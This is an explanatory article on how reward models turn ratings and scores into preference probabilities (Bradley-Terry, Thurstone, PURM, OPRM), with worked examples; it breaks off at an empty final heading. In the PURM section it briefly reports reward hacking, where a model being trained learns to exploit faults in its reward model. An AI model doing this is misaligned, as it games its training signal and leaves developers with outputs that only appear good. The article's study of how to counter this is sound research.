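# Deriving Pairwise Preferences from Ordinal Ratings and from Continuous Reward Scores

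## Ratings, reward scores and preference probabilities

Developers of language models need to know which of a model's possible answers to a request are better, so they collect judgments from human annotators or from other models. Some judges compare two answers and pick one. Others grade each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, and a developer can still derive a preference from the grades alone. If one answer usually earns a 4 and another usually earns a 3, a judge would probably pick the first. The formula for the probability of that choice depends on whether the developer treats the grades as measurements on a continuous scale or as a few ordered categories with no fixed distance between them.

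### Why developers train reward models

A pretrained language model has learned to continue text from the internet, which is a different skill from following instructions well. Developers often teach this second skill with reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number (the reward), and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The rules of chess determine the reward for a game, but no such rules exist for a request like "explain this clearly". *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that rewards are often missing or hard to specify in real applications, and that a badly written reward function can produce unpredictable behaviour.

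People can supply the missing judgement, and comparing answers is the easiest way to do it. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training from human feedback, Lambert observes that people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. But reinforcement learning needs scores for far more fresh outputs than annotators could read. Developers therefore train a reward model to score outputs by how well people or other graders would like them. The trained model can score new outputs without further paid annotation, which is the main advantage that *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes. The same work calls the reward model an imperfect proxy, especially for outputs unlike those in its training data.

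The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank competing outputs. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sample answers. They then trained a reward model on the rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred outputs from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

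The reward model in that project was a language model with its last layer removed so that it produced one real number instead of a prediction of the next word. That number is the reward score, written here as $r(x, y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the output.

### One pair of outputs judged in three ways

The annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) include an example with the prompt "Discuss the benefits of renewable energy sources." Output A mentions solar and wind power, contrasts them with exhaustible fossil fuels, and adds that a transition would improve public health by reducing air and water pollution. Output B mentions solar, wind and hydro power, lower greenhouse gas emissions, and the conservation of resources for future generations. Both are short and sensible, but the guidelines rank A higher because of what it adds about the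 transition.

An annotator could record a judgement of this pair in any of the following forms. The two grades in the middle row are invented for illustration, but the strength in the last row comes from the guidelines.

| Form of judgement | What the annotator records | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | A is better | How much better, and whether either output is good |
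| A grade for each output | A gets 4 out of 5, B gets 3 | Which output the annotator would choose if the grades were equal |
| Graded comparison | A is "better", the middle of three strengths | Whether either output is good |

Annotators can disagree about which of two outputs is better. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a model that predicts judgements has to predict a probability. The preference probability, written $P(A \succ B \mid x)$, is the probability that a judge finds output A better than output B for the same prompt $x$. A value of 0.5 means the judge is equally likely to prefer either output.

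### Order and distance

The grades 4 and 3 in the table are ordinal ratings. They come from a finite ordered set in which the order is meaningful but the distances between values may not be. A patient who describes their health as "good" places it above "reasonable" and below "excellent" but does not indicate how far apart the three are. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30, although the zero point is a convention. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the distinction between ordinal and interval scales in 1946.

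Most grading schemes for model outputs descend from the Likert scale, a survey tool that the psychologist Rensis Likert introduced in 1932, with answers running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers now use the name loosely for almost any short ordered scale. The numbers on such a scale are labels for descriptions, which need not be evenly spaced. Suppose that on a scale for factual answers, 2 means "contains a serious error", 3 means "correct but incomplete" and 4 means "correct and complete". A reader who relies on the answer will probably care much more about the step from 2 to 3, which removes a serious error, than about the step from 3 to 4, which adds some detail, even though each step is one point.

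Arithmetic on ordinal grades, such as averaging, depends on the distances between categories, which the annotators did not report. Suppose two annotators give output C grades of 3 and 3, and output D grades of 2 and 4. Both outputs average 3. Renumbering the five categories as 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 keeps their order but widens the gap between the second and third, so C averages 6 and D averages 4.5. Renumbering them as 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 instead widens the gap between the third and fourth, so C averages 3 and D averages 5. The annotators' judgements are the same in all three cases.

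Some reward models nevertheless treat grades as interval measurements. Wang and colleagues trained what they call a regression reward model to predict the grade itself by minimising squared error. That loss penalises a prediction of 2 for an output graded 3 as much as a prediction of 3 for an output graded 4, which assumes that the grades are evenly spaced. This may be a reasonable approximation for a carefully worded scale, but the grades alone cannot confirm it.

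### The Bradley-Terry model

Binary choices avoid the problem of distances at the point of collection, because the annotator never gives a number. The developer then needs a rule that connects the choices to reward scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) describes it as the prevalent way to relate a reward model to preference probabilities. It makes the preference probability a function of the difference between two reward scores:

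$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any real number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.9 and B scores 1.2, the difference is 0.7 and the preference probability is

$$\sigma(0.7) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.7}} \approx 0.668$$

About two judges in three should prefer A. The probability that a judge prefers B is $\sigma(-0.7) \approx 0.332$, so the two add up to 1 and the model leaves no room for a tie. The difference in scores also has a direct reading as the logarithm of the odds: $e^{0.7}$ is about 2.01, which means odds of roughly two to one for A. (The same formula appears if each output's score carries random noise of a particular shape, so there is more behind it than convenience.)

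Training runs the formula backwards. The developer has pairs in which annotators chose one output, $y_c$, and rejected the other, $y_r$, and looks for scores that make those choices probable. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the annotator made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

With the scores above, the loss is 0.403 if the annotator chose A and 1.103 if the annotator chose B. Training shifts the difference between the scores in favor of the annotator's choice, by an amount proportional to one minus the probability of that choice. This factor is 0.332 if the annotator chose A and 0.668 if the annotator chose B, which had the lower score. The scale of the scores depends on how often annotators agree. If many annotators judge the same pair and 66.8% of them prefer A, the average loss is lowest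 when A's score is about 0.7 higher than B's.

Rankings can also be converted into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine outputs, and a ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs. Those pairs are far from independent, since each output appears in eight of them. When they shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

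The Bradley-Terry model rests on the strong assumption that one number per output is enough to explain people's choices. Lambert objects that preferences change with context and framing, have several dimensions, and for complicated choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Scores can't reproduce such a circle, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A also scores above C, and the model gives A more than an even chance against C.

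### What happens when the scores shift or stretch

Because the formula uses only the difference between the two scores, adding the same constant to both does not change the preference probability. For example, raising 1.9 and 1.2 by ten leaves it at 0.668. The loss does not change either, so training on comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting their scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. The constant can even differ between prompts, since annotators only compare outputs for the same prompt. The loss alone therefore does not make scores comparable across prompts, such as one about photosynthesis and one about tax law. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that purely relative scores also make it hard to set a threshold above which an output counts as good enough.

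Multiplying both scores by a positive constant keeps the two outputs in the same order, but it makes the difference between their scores larger or smaller, which changes the preference probability.

| Change to the scores | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.668 |
| Add 10 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 0.7 | 0.668 |
| Multiply by 3 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.891 |
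| Multiply by 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.587 |

Reward scores in this model therefore behave like an interval scale with a fixed unit. Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit without loss because the size of a degree is arbitrary, but a difference of 1 between two reward scores always means odds of about 2.7 to one. So two reward models can rank every pair of outputs the same way and still give very different preference probabilities. A test that only counts correct choices does not detect this difference. RewardBench, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, is such a test. It checks whether the reward model gives the right output the higher score in each of 2,985 tasks, so tripling every score would not change the result.

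### Graded outputs and graded comparisons

Categories can describe either a single output or a comparison of two outputs, and the field often uses the same terms for both. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate the overall quality of each output on a Likert scale from 1 to 7. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Likert-scale preferences are instead judgements of a pair, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Lambert shows two scales for judging pairs, a five-point one with a tie in the middle and an eight-point one that forces the annotator to choose one output. The word "ordinal" is also ambiguous. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* it refers to the judgement of a pair, while in the ordinal probabilistic reward model (OPRM), which predicts how likely an output is to receive each grade, it refers to the rating of a single output.

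When each output is graded separately, the data don't record which of two outputs is preferred. The preference must be computed from either the two grades or the two sets of grade probabilities. If both outputs receive the same grade, the developer must decide what the tie means.

In a graded comparison, the annotator assigns a single category to a pair of outputs. The usual models give each output a continuous reward score, as Bradley-Terry does, and relate the strength of the judgement to the difference between the scores, using either a fixed margin or cut points learned from the data. The annotator can state a tie directly if the scale includes one.

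Individual grades and graded comparisons cannot replace each other. Wang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One output answers 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct answer is early morning the next day. Two low grades would show that both outputs are wrong, but a graded comparison cannot, so the guidelines needed a separate option, "neither response is valid", for such cases.

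Ratings can also miss preferences that direct comparisons reveal. The annotators for that dataset graded each output on a five-point scale and then compared the two, with no option to declare a tie. Among pairs with equal helpfulness grades, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one output.

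## Preference as the chance that one continuous score exceeds another

The Bradley-Terry model gives each output one fixed number, and the logistic function supplies all the uncertainty about which output a judge will choose. A more general approach puts the uncertainty into the scores themselves. Suppose that each judge who reads output A forms an impression of its quality, and that these impressions vary. The score of A is then a random variable $S_A$, the score of B is another one, $S_B$, and the judge prefers the output with the higher score on that occasion:

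$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = P(S_A > S_B)$$

Economists call this a random utility model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe one way the randomness could arise. Each output has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator chooses the output with the higher sum. The choice looks random only because the developer doesn't know which annotator will judge the pair.

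### From two densities to one probability

A continuous score has a density, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that the score falls there. Call the two densities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and assume for now that the scores are independent. The preference probability adds up every combination in which A scores higher:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \int\!\!\int \mathbb{1}(s > t)\, p_A(s)\, p_B(t)\, dt\, ds$$

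The indicator $\mathbb{1}(s > t)$ equals 1 when A's score $s$ is above B's score $t$, and 0 otherwise. For any fixed $s$ it keeps only the values of $t$ below $s$, so the inner integral is just the probability that B scores below $s$. That probability is B's cumulative distribution function, $F_B(s)$, which leaves a single integral:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \int p_A(s)\, F_B(s)\, ds$$

For example, suppose A's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 5, and B's anywhere between 2 and 4. Then $p_A$ is 1/2 on its range, and $F_B(s)$ rises from 0 at 2 to 1 at 4:

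$$\int_3^4 \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{s-2}{2}\, ds + \int_4^5 \frac{1}{2}\, ds = 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.875$$

B can win only if both scores land between 3 and 4, which happens a quarter of the time. B wins half of those cases, so its overall chance of winning is 1/8.

Two continuous scores are equal with probability zero, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes for its random utility examples, so this model needs no rule for ties. The preference probability also stays the same when both scores go through the same strictly increasing transformation, because the higher score remains higher. Tripling the scores here also triples the noise, whereas tripling two Bradley-Terry scores changed the preference probability earlier because the gap tripled while the noise stayed the same size.

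### Gumbel noise and the Bradley-Terry model

The integral has a simple answer for some densities. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, also called the type I extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right. Add independent Gumbel noise of scale 1 to the reward scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. The cumulative distribution function of B's score is then $F_B(s) = \exp(-e^{-(s - r_B)})$, and A's has the same form. Differentiating A's function gives its density, and the substitution $u = e^{-s}$ turns the integral into an ordinary exponential one:

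$$\int_0^\infty e^{r_A}\, e^{-u\,(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})}\, du = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. A shorter derivation starts from the difference between the two scores. *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) states that the difference between two extreme value variables is logistic, and lecture notes from EPFL add the condition that both variables must have the same scale. If that scale is $b$ instead of 1, the preference probability becomes $\sigma((r_A - r_B)/b)$.

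### Normal noise and Thurstone's model

The other classic choice is the normal distribution. Let A's score have mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and B's have $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$. A wins when that difference is positive, so

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

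where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published this model in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, but used it in reverse. He converted the proportion of judgements that favoured one stimulus into a number of standard deviations, and from that worked out how far apart the two stimuli lay on a psychological scale. The complete law, which he restated in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, also includes a correlation between the two errors, which the formula above sets to zero. His *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* later compared two simplifications: Case III, which lets each stimulus have its own dispersion, and Case V, which makes all dispersions equal.

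If two independent Gaussian scores have means of 0.5 and 0 and variances of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the preference probability is $\Phi(0.354) \approx 0.638$. The Bradley-Terry model gives $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$ for the same gap. The two probabilities are not quite comparable because the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise of scale 1, which has a variance of $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

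| Noise on each score | Standard deviation of the difference | Preference probability for a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, scale 1 (Bradley-Terry) | 1.81 | 0.622 |
| Normal, variance 1 | 1.41 | 0.638 |
| Normal, variance 1.64 | 1.81 | 0.609 |

With equal variance, the normal model gives a lower probability than the logistic model because the logistic distribution is more sharply peaked in the middle. The normal model's figure of 0.638 is higher here only because its variance is smaller.

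The choice of curve also affects training. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares the logistic and normal curves in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When the model has no preference between two outputs, the normal version pushes them apart about 1.6 times as hard. The gap widens when the model disagrees strongly with a label. At a scaled difference of −3, the logistic push is 0.95 and the normal push is 3.28, so a mislabelled pair distorts training more under normal noise. Sun, Shen and Ton attribute the logistic curve's popularity to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. They also argue that a reward model used only to pick the best output just needs to rank outputs correctly, in which case the choice of curve matters less.

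### When the integral has a closed form

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* starts from the same single integral. The paper states that the continuous objective has no closed-form solution and requires Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates the integral from random draws. It therefore uses a finite set of ratings instead, so that the integral becomes a sum.

The statement is correct for densities of arbitrary shape but wrong for continuous scores in general, because the Gumbel, normal and uniform cases above all have exact answers. The paper itself presents Bradley-Terry, which has a closed form, as a special case of its continuous model. Developers can also learn variances without sampling. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every output, puts them into Thurstone's formula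 and trains on the resulting likelihood directly.

The proof that Bradley-Terry is a special case also has a gap. The paper's general model confines scores to a bounded interval from $a$ to $b$, but the proof integrates over the whole real line and assumes that the score difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives some probability to differences of any size. Two scores between 1 and 9 can never differ by more than 8, so their difference can't be logistic. Mapping the real line into the interval with an increasing function, such as $1 + 8\sigma(s)$, repairs the gap because it leaves every preference probability unchanged. Gumbel scores mapped this way stay within the interval and still produce Bradley-Terry probabilities, although their difference is no longer logistic.

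### What a richer density adds

Giving each output a variance as well as a mean score can distinguish an output that every judge finds mediocre from one that some judges love and others dislike, which a single score can't do. Under Thurstone's model, if A and B have means of 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, raising A's standard deviation to 3 lowers the probability that A is preferred from 0.638 to 0.563. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the variance to detect hidden context, its term for anything that affects the judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator is. Its mean-and-variance version minimises the negative log probability that the preferred output has the higher utility. In a synthetic experiment, it assigned high variance to the alternatives whose comparisons depended on hidden context.

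Variance alone has a limit, though. With normal scores, the output with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, however wide the distributions are. Disagreement with two peaks can reverse that. Suppose 40% of judges give A scores centred on 3 and the other 60% give it scores centred on −1, while all judges give B scores centred on 0. Let every group have a standard deviation of 0.5. A has the higher mean, 0.6 against 0, but

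$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = 0.4\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{0.707}\right) + 0.6\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1}{0.707}\right) \approx 0.447$$

Most judges prefer B, but a single normal distribution with A's mean and variance would put the chance that A beats B at 0.613 and so pick the wrong output. This example also needs no sampling. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* points out that when judges come in several types with normal scores, the overall preference is the average of Thurstone's formula over the types, and this average need not fit the formula itself.

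*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows scores to follow almost any distribution by attaching a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, to a reward model. For one pair, the researchers collected 100 scores from each of three systems. The diffusion model's scores formed several separate peaks. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which generates its verdict as text, produced one narrow peak, and ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, returned the same value every time. The paper calls this evidence qualitative, since it covers a single example. Several peaks in the model's scores also don't establish that human judges fall into the same groups.

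### What sampling and integration cost

In *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, the economist Kenneth Train writes that researchers turned to simulation because computers cannot integrate. The simplest simulation draws a score for each output many times and counts how often A's score is higher. If the true probability is 0.638, 100 draws give a standard error of about 0.048, and reducing it to 0.005 takes roughly 10,000 draws.

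Counting causes a worse problem in training, because a small change to the model's parameters usually leaves every simulated winner the same, so the count provides no gradient. Developers can avoid this by drawing only A's score $s$ and averaging $F_B(s)$, which changes smoothly, if they can compute $F_B$. The loss is still too high on average when there are few draws, because it takes the logarithm of a noisy estimate.

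Numerical integration avoids the random error of sampling. If the model gives its density at any point, a developer can evaluate the single integral on a grid of, say, 100 scores, which takes trivial computation compared with running a language model with billions of parameters. The claim in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* that the continuous approach is computationally intractable therefore seems too strong for a one-dimensional score. The paper's timing experiment doesn't test this claim, because it compares the discrete model only with Bradley-Terry. Sampling is harder to avoid for a model like the diffusion one, which produces draws without directly giving a density.

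### A reward model that predicts a mean and a variance

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a continuous model of this kind, which they call PURM. The network has two outputs for each answer, a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation, and these define a normal distribution of scores. The preference probability is not the chance that one score exceeds the other, however. PURM averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible score differences:

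$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \int \sigma(z)\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(z \,\middle|\, \mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}\right) dz$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density with the stated mean and standard deviation. The logistic function replaces the indicator, so a higher score makes a win more likely without guaranteeing it. This is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each score in addition to its normal variation. With means of 0.5 and 0 and unit variances, PURM's formula gives about 0.590, while Thurstone's gives 0.638. As the variances shrink to zero, PURM's result approaches the Bradley-Terry value of 0.622, and Thurstone's approaches 1.

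The integral of a logistic function against a normal density has no elementary solution, so Sun and colleagues estimate it by sampling, although the training objective is described in the paper as closed-form. They draw standard normal noise, multiply it by the standard deviation of the score difference and add the difference in means, so that training can adjust both quantities. Replacing the logistic function with $\Phi$ would make sampling unnecessary and give the exact answer $\Phi\big((\mu_A - \mu_B)/\sqrt{1 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}\big)$.

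The training data has no variance labels, so the model has to learn the variances from the comparisons. Sun and colleagues explain this by the shape of the logistic curve. A smaller variance raises the likelihood when the model ranks a pair correctly, and a larger one raises it when the model ranks the pair wrongly. This argument holds the means fixed. If the means can also change, comparisons of a single pair can't determine its variance. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer A, the model can match that figure with no variance and a gap of 0.85 between the means, or with more variance and a wider gap, and the likelihood is the same.

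The team measures an output's uncertainty by how much its distribution overlaps with those of many other outputs, instead of by its standard deviation. To test the measure, they reversed a growing share of the training labels. Uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. It was also higher on mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on ordinary chat. But overlap depends on the distance between the means as well as on the variances. Conflicting labels pull the means together, so the label test doesn't show that the variances themselves increase with disagreement.

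On RewardBench, PURM chose the right output 84.2% of the time, compared with 82.9% for Bradley-Terry and 84.8% for the average of five separately trained Bradley-Terry models. PURM's gain over Bradley-Terry was larger in reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to exploit faults in its reward model (reward hacking). Sun and colleagues subtracted ten times the uncertainty from each mean score and used the result to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Its best win rate against answers from GPT-4o was 54.7%, at step 960, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The Bradley-Terry run peaked at 49.1%, at step 640. Without the penalty, PURM performed about as well as Bradley-Terry, so the improvement came from discounting scores by their uncertainty, not from the new preference formula. PURM's normal density has only one peak, so it can widen when judges disagree about an output but can't show that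 they fall into two groups.

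## Preference as a sum over rating categories

Each grade has its own probability, so a rating distribution can have two peaks, unlike PURM's normal density. For example, 45% of judges might give an output a 2, 45% a 4, and 10% a 3. Because the set of grades is finite, the integral over scores becomes a short sum, so the preference probability is easy to compute for a distribution of any shape.

### Deriving the formula

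Suppose the scale has $K$ ordered categories, numbered from 1 to $K$. Let $R_A$ be the rating that output A receives, and let $p_A(k)$ be the probability that this rating is $k$. A beats B if A gets $k$ and B gets anything lower. If the two ratings are independent, the probability of that combination is $p_A(k)$ times the probability that B's rating is below $k$. A receives only one rating, so the cases for different values of $k$ never overlap and their probabilities add up:

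$$P(R_A > R_B) = \sum_{k=2}^{K} p_A(k) \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} p_B(j)$$

The outer sum starts at 2 because no rating is lower than 1. The formula has the same structure as the single integral for continuous scores, with A's rating probabilities in place of its density and a running total of B's rating probabilities in place of its cumulative distribution function. The running total stops at $k-1$, so equal ratings don't count as a win and the result is the strict win probability.

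Take a five-point scale on which A's rating distribution is (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) and B's is (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1).

| Rating | Probability for A | Probability for B | Probability that B is lower | Contribution to A's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

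The last column adds up to 0.56, which is A's strict win probability. The same calculation with the outputs swapped gives B a strict win probability of 0.20. The remaining 0.24 is the probability of a tie, which this formula doesn't count as a win for either output.

The calculation uses only the order of the grades. Renumbering the categories as 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 preserves that order, so A's strict win probability stays at 0.56, but the average grade rises from 3.7 to 6.4 for A and from 3.0 to 5.1 for B. If a developer used these averages as Bradley-Terry reward scores, the same judgements would give a preference probability of 0.668 before the renumbering and 0.786 after it.

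Rating distributions can also produce circular preferences, which Bradley-Terry scores cannot. For example, if three outputs are rated on a nine-point scale, F might be equally likely to get 2, 4 or 9, G to get 1, 6 or 8, and H to get 3, 5 or 7. Then F beats G, G beats H, and H beats F, each in five of the nine possible combinations of ratings. All three outputs have an average rating of 5, so ranking them by average would show a tie instead of the circle.

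### From digit tokens to a preference probability

OPRM applies this formula to probabilities that a language model already produces. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (ICLR 2026) describes the procedure, which starts with a prompt instructing the model to act as an expert evaluator of text. The prompt contains the scoring criteria (helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness for general data), the conversation so far and one candidate output. It then describes a scale from 1 to 9, on which 1 to 3 mean bad performance, 4 to 6 normal and 7 to 9 good. It ends with "Score:", so the natural continuation is a digit.

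A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single digits. At the end of the prompt, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. OPRM keeps the probabilities of the nine digits and divides each by their total:

$$p(k) = \frac{P(\text{next token is } k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{9} P(\text{next token is } j)}$$

For instance, if the nine digits have a combined probability of 0.9 and the digit 7 has 0.36, the normalised probability of a 7 is 0.4. This technique comes from earlier work and needs no new parameters. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) reads rating probabilities in the same way from a model that judges images, then averages the ratings to get a reward.

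Normalising over the nine digits removes all other tokens from the calculation. The model computes token probabilities from raw scores called logits, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total over all tokens. Dividing each digit's probability by the sum of the digit probabilities cancels that total, so the rating distribution depends only on the nine digit logits. It would be the same even if the digits had a combined probability of only 0.01 and the model was about to write a word instead. The loss therefore does not directly train the model to answer with a digit.

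The developer repeats these steps for the second output in a separate prompt, so the model never reads the two outputs side by side. Multiplying every probability in one distribution by every probability in the other gives a joint table. For the five-point example, the table looks like this, with A's wins in bold:

| | B gets 1 | B gets 2 | B gets 3 | B gets 4 | B gets 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
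| A gets 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A gets 2 | **0.01** | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A gets 3 | **0.03** | **0.06** | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| A gets 4 | **0.04** | **0.08** | **0.16** | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| A gets 5 | **0.02** | **0.04** | **0.08** | **0.04** | 0.02 |

The bold cells form a triangle and add up to 0.56. In OPRM's table of 81 cells, 36 are wins for the first output, 36 are wins for the second and 9 are ties.

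Training minimises the negative logarithm of the strict win probability of the output the annotator chose. If the annotator chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.56 \approx 0.580$. If the annotator chose B, it is $-\log 0.20 \approx 1.609$. The basic version of OPRM needs only these choices as training data, so it learns to predict a distribution of ratings without any human ratings. To give an output a single reward score, OPRM takes the mean of its predicted rating distribution, which treats the nine grades as evenly spaced.

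### Why training separates the two distributions

Let $J$ be the strict win probability of the chosen output, and let the subscripts $c$ and $r$ stand for chosen and rejected. Each probability appears in $J$ only once, multiplied by the probability that the other output's rating is lower or higher, so the derivatives are simple:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p_c(k)} = P(R_r < k), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p_r(k)} = P(R_c > k)$$

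The probabilities in each distribution must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Suppose that a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the chosen output's probability moves from rating $k$ to rating $k+1$. The change in $J$ is

$$\varepsilon\,\big[P(R_r < k+1) - P(R_r < k)\big] = \varepsilon\, p_r(k)$$

This is never negative, so moving the chosen output's probability up the scale never lowers $J$. Similarly, moving $\varepsilon$ of the rejected output's probability down from $k+1$ to $k$ adds $\varepsilon\, p_c(k+1)$. The gain depends on how often the other output gets the rating in question. In the example, moving 0.05 of A's probability from 3 to 4 raises $J$ from 0.56 to 0.58, because B gets a 3 40% of the time. Moving the same amount from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01, because B gets a 4 20% of the time.

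Training adjusts the logits, and the gradient of the loss with respect to them has a useful interpretation. Let $z_c(k)$ be the chosen output's logit for rating $k$. Raising it increases $p_c(k)$ and shrinks the other eight probabilities in proportion, which gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_c(k)} = p_c(k)\big[P(R_r < k) - J\big]$$

The loss is $-\log J$, so its derivative is this expression divided by $-J$:

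$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_c(k)} = p_c(k) - \frac{p_c(k)\,P(R_r < k)}{J} = p_c(k) - P(R_c = k \mid R_c > R_r)$$

The last term is the probability that the chosen output received rating $k$, given that it won. Each training step therefore moves the distribution towards the one it would have if the annotator's choice were already certain. The rejected output follows the same rule. If the annotator chose A, the two distributions compare with their targets as follows:

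| Rating | A now | A, given that A won | B now | B, given that A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.2 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.161 | 0.4 | 0.429 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.321 | 0.1 | 0 |

A's logits rise for ratings 4 and 5 and fall for 2 and 3. B's logits rise for ratings 1 to 3 and fall for 4 and 5. B's logit for 3 rises slightly because B often gets a 3 when it loses to A.

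*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* concludes that training drives the chosen output towards the highest rating and the rejected output towards the lowest. The direction is correct, but the gradient from a single pair can nearly vanish before the outputs reach those extremes. If the chosen output almost always gets a 6 and the rejected one almost always gets a 3, then $J$ is close to 1 and the gradient is close to zero.

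Ratings of 9 and 8 would produce nearly the same loss as ratings of 2 and 1. OPRM's loss therefore leaves the absolute level of a pair's ratings largely undetermined, much as the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point of the scores undetermined. The finite scale constrains the level somewhat, since an output that beats many others of varied quality must be rated high enough to leave lower ratings for them. Otherwise, the meaning of a 7 has to come from the descriptions in the prompt and from what the language model already associates with the digits.

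The published examples suggest that OPRM's ratings can indicate how good an answer is, as well as which answer is better. In one, the task is to find the area of a rectangle whose length is twice its width and whose diagonal is $5\sqrt{5}$. OPRM's average rating was 7.04 for the correct answer, 50, and 3.63 for an incorrect answer, 250. The Bradley-Terry model's scores were 0.03 and −2.70, which rank the answers correctly but don't indicate that the first is good. The team also developed region flooding tuning, which adds "good", "normal" and "bad" labels to the training data to tie the ratings more firmly to quality.

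### What the shape of a learned distribution means

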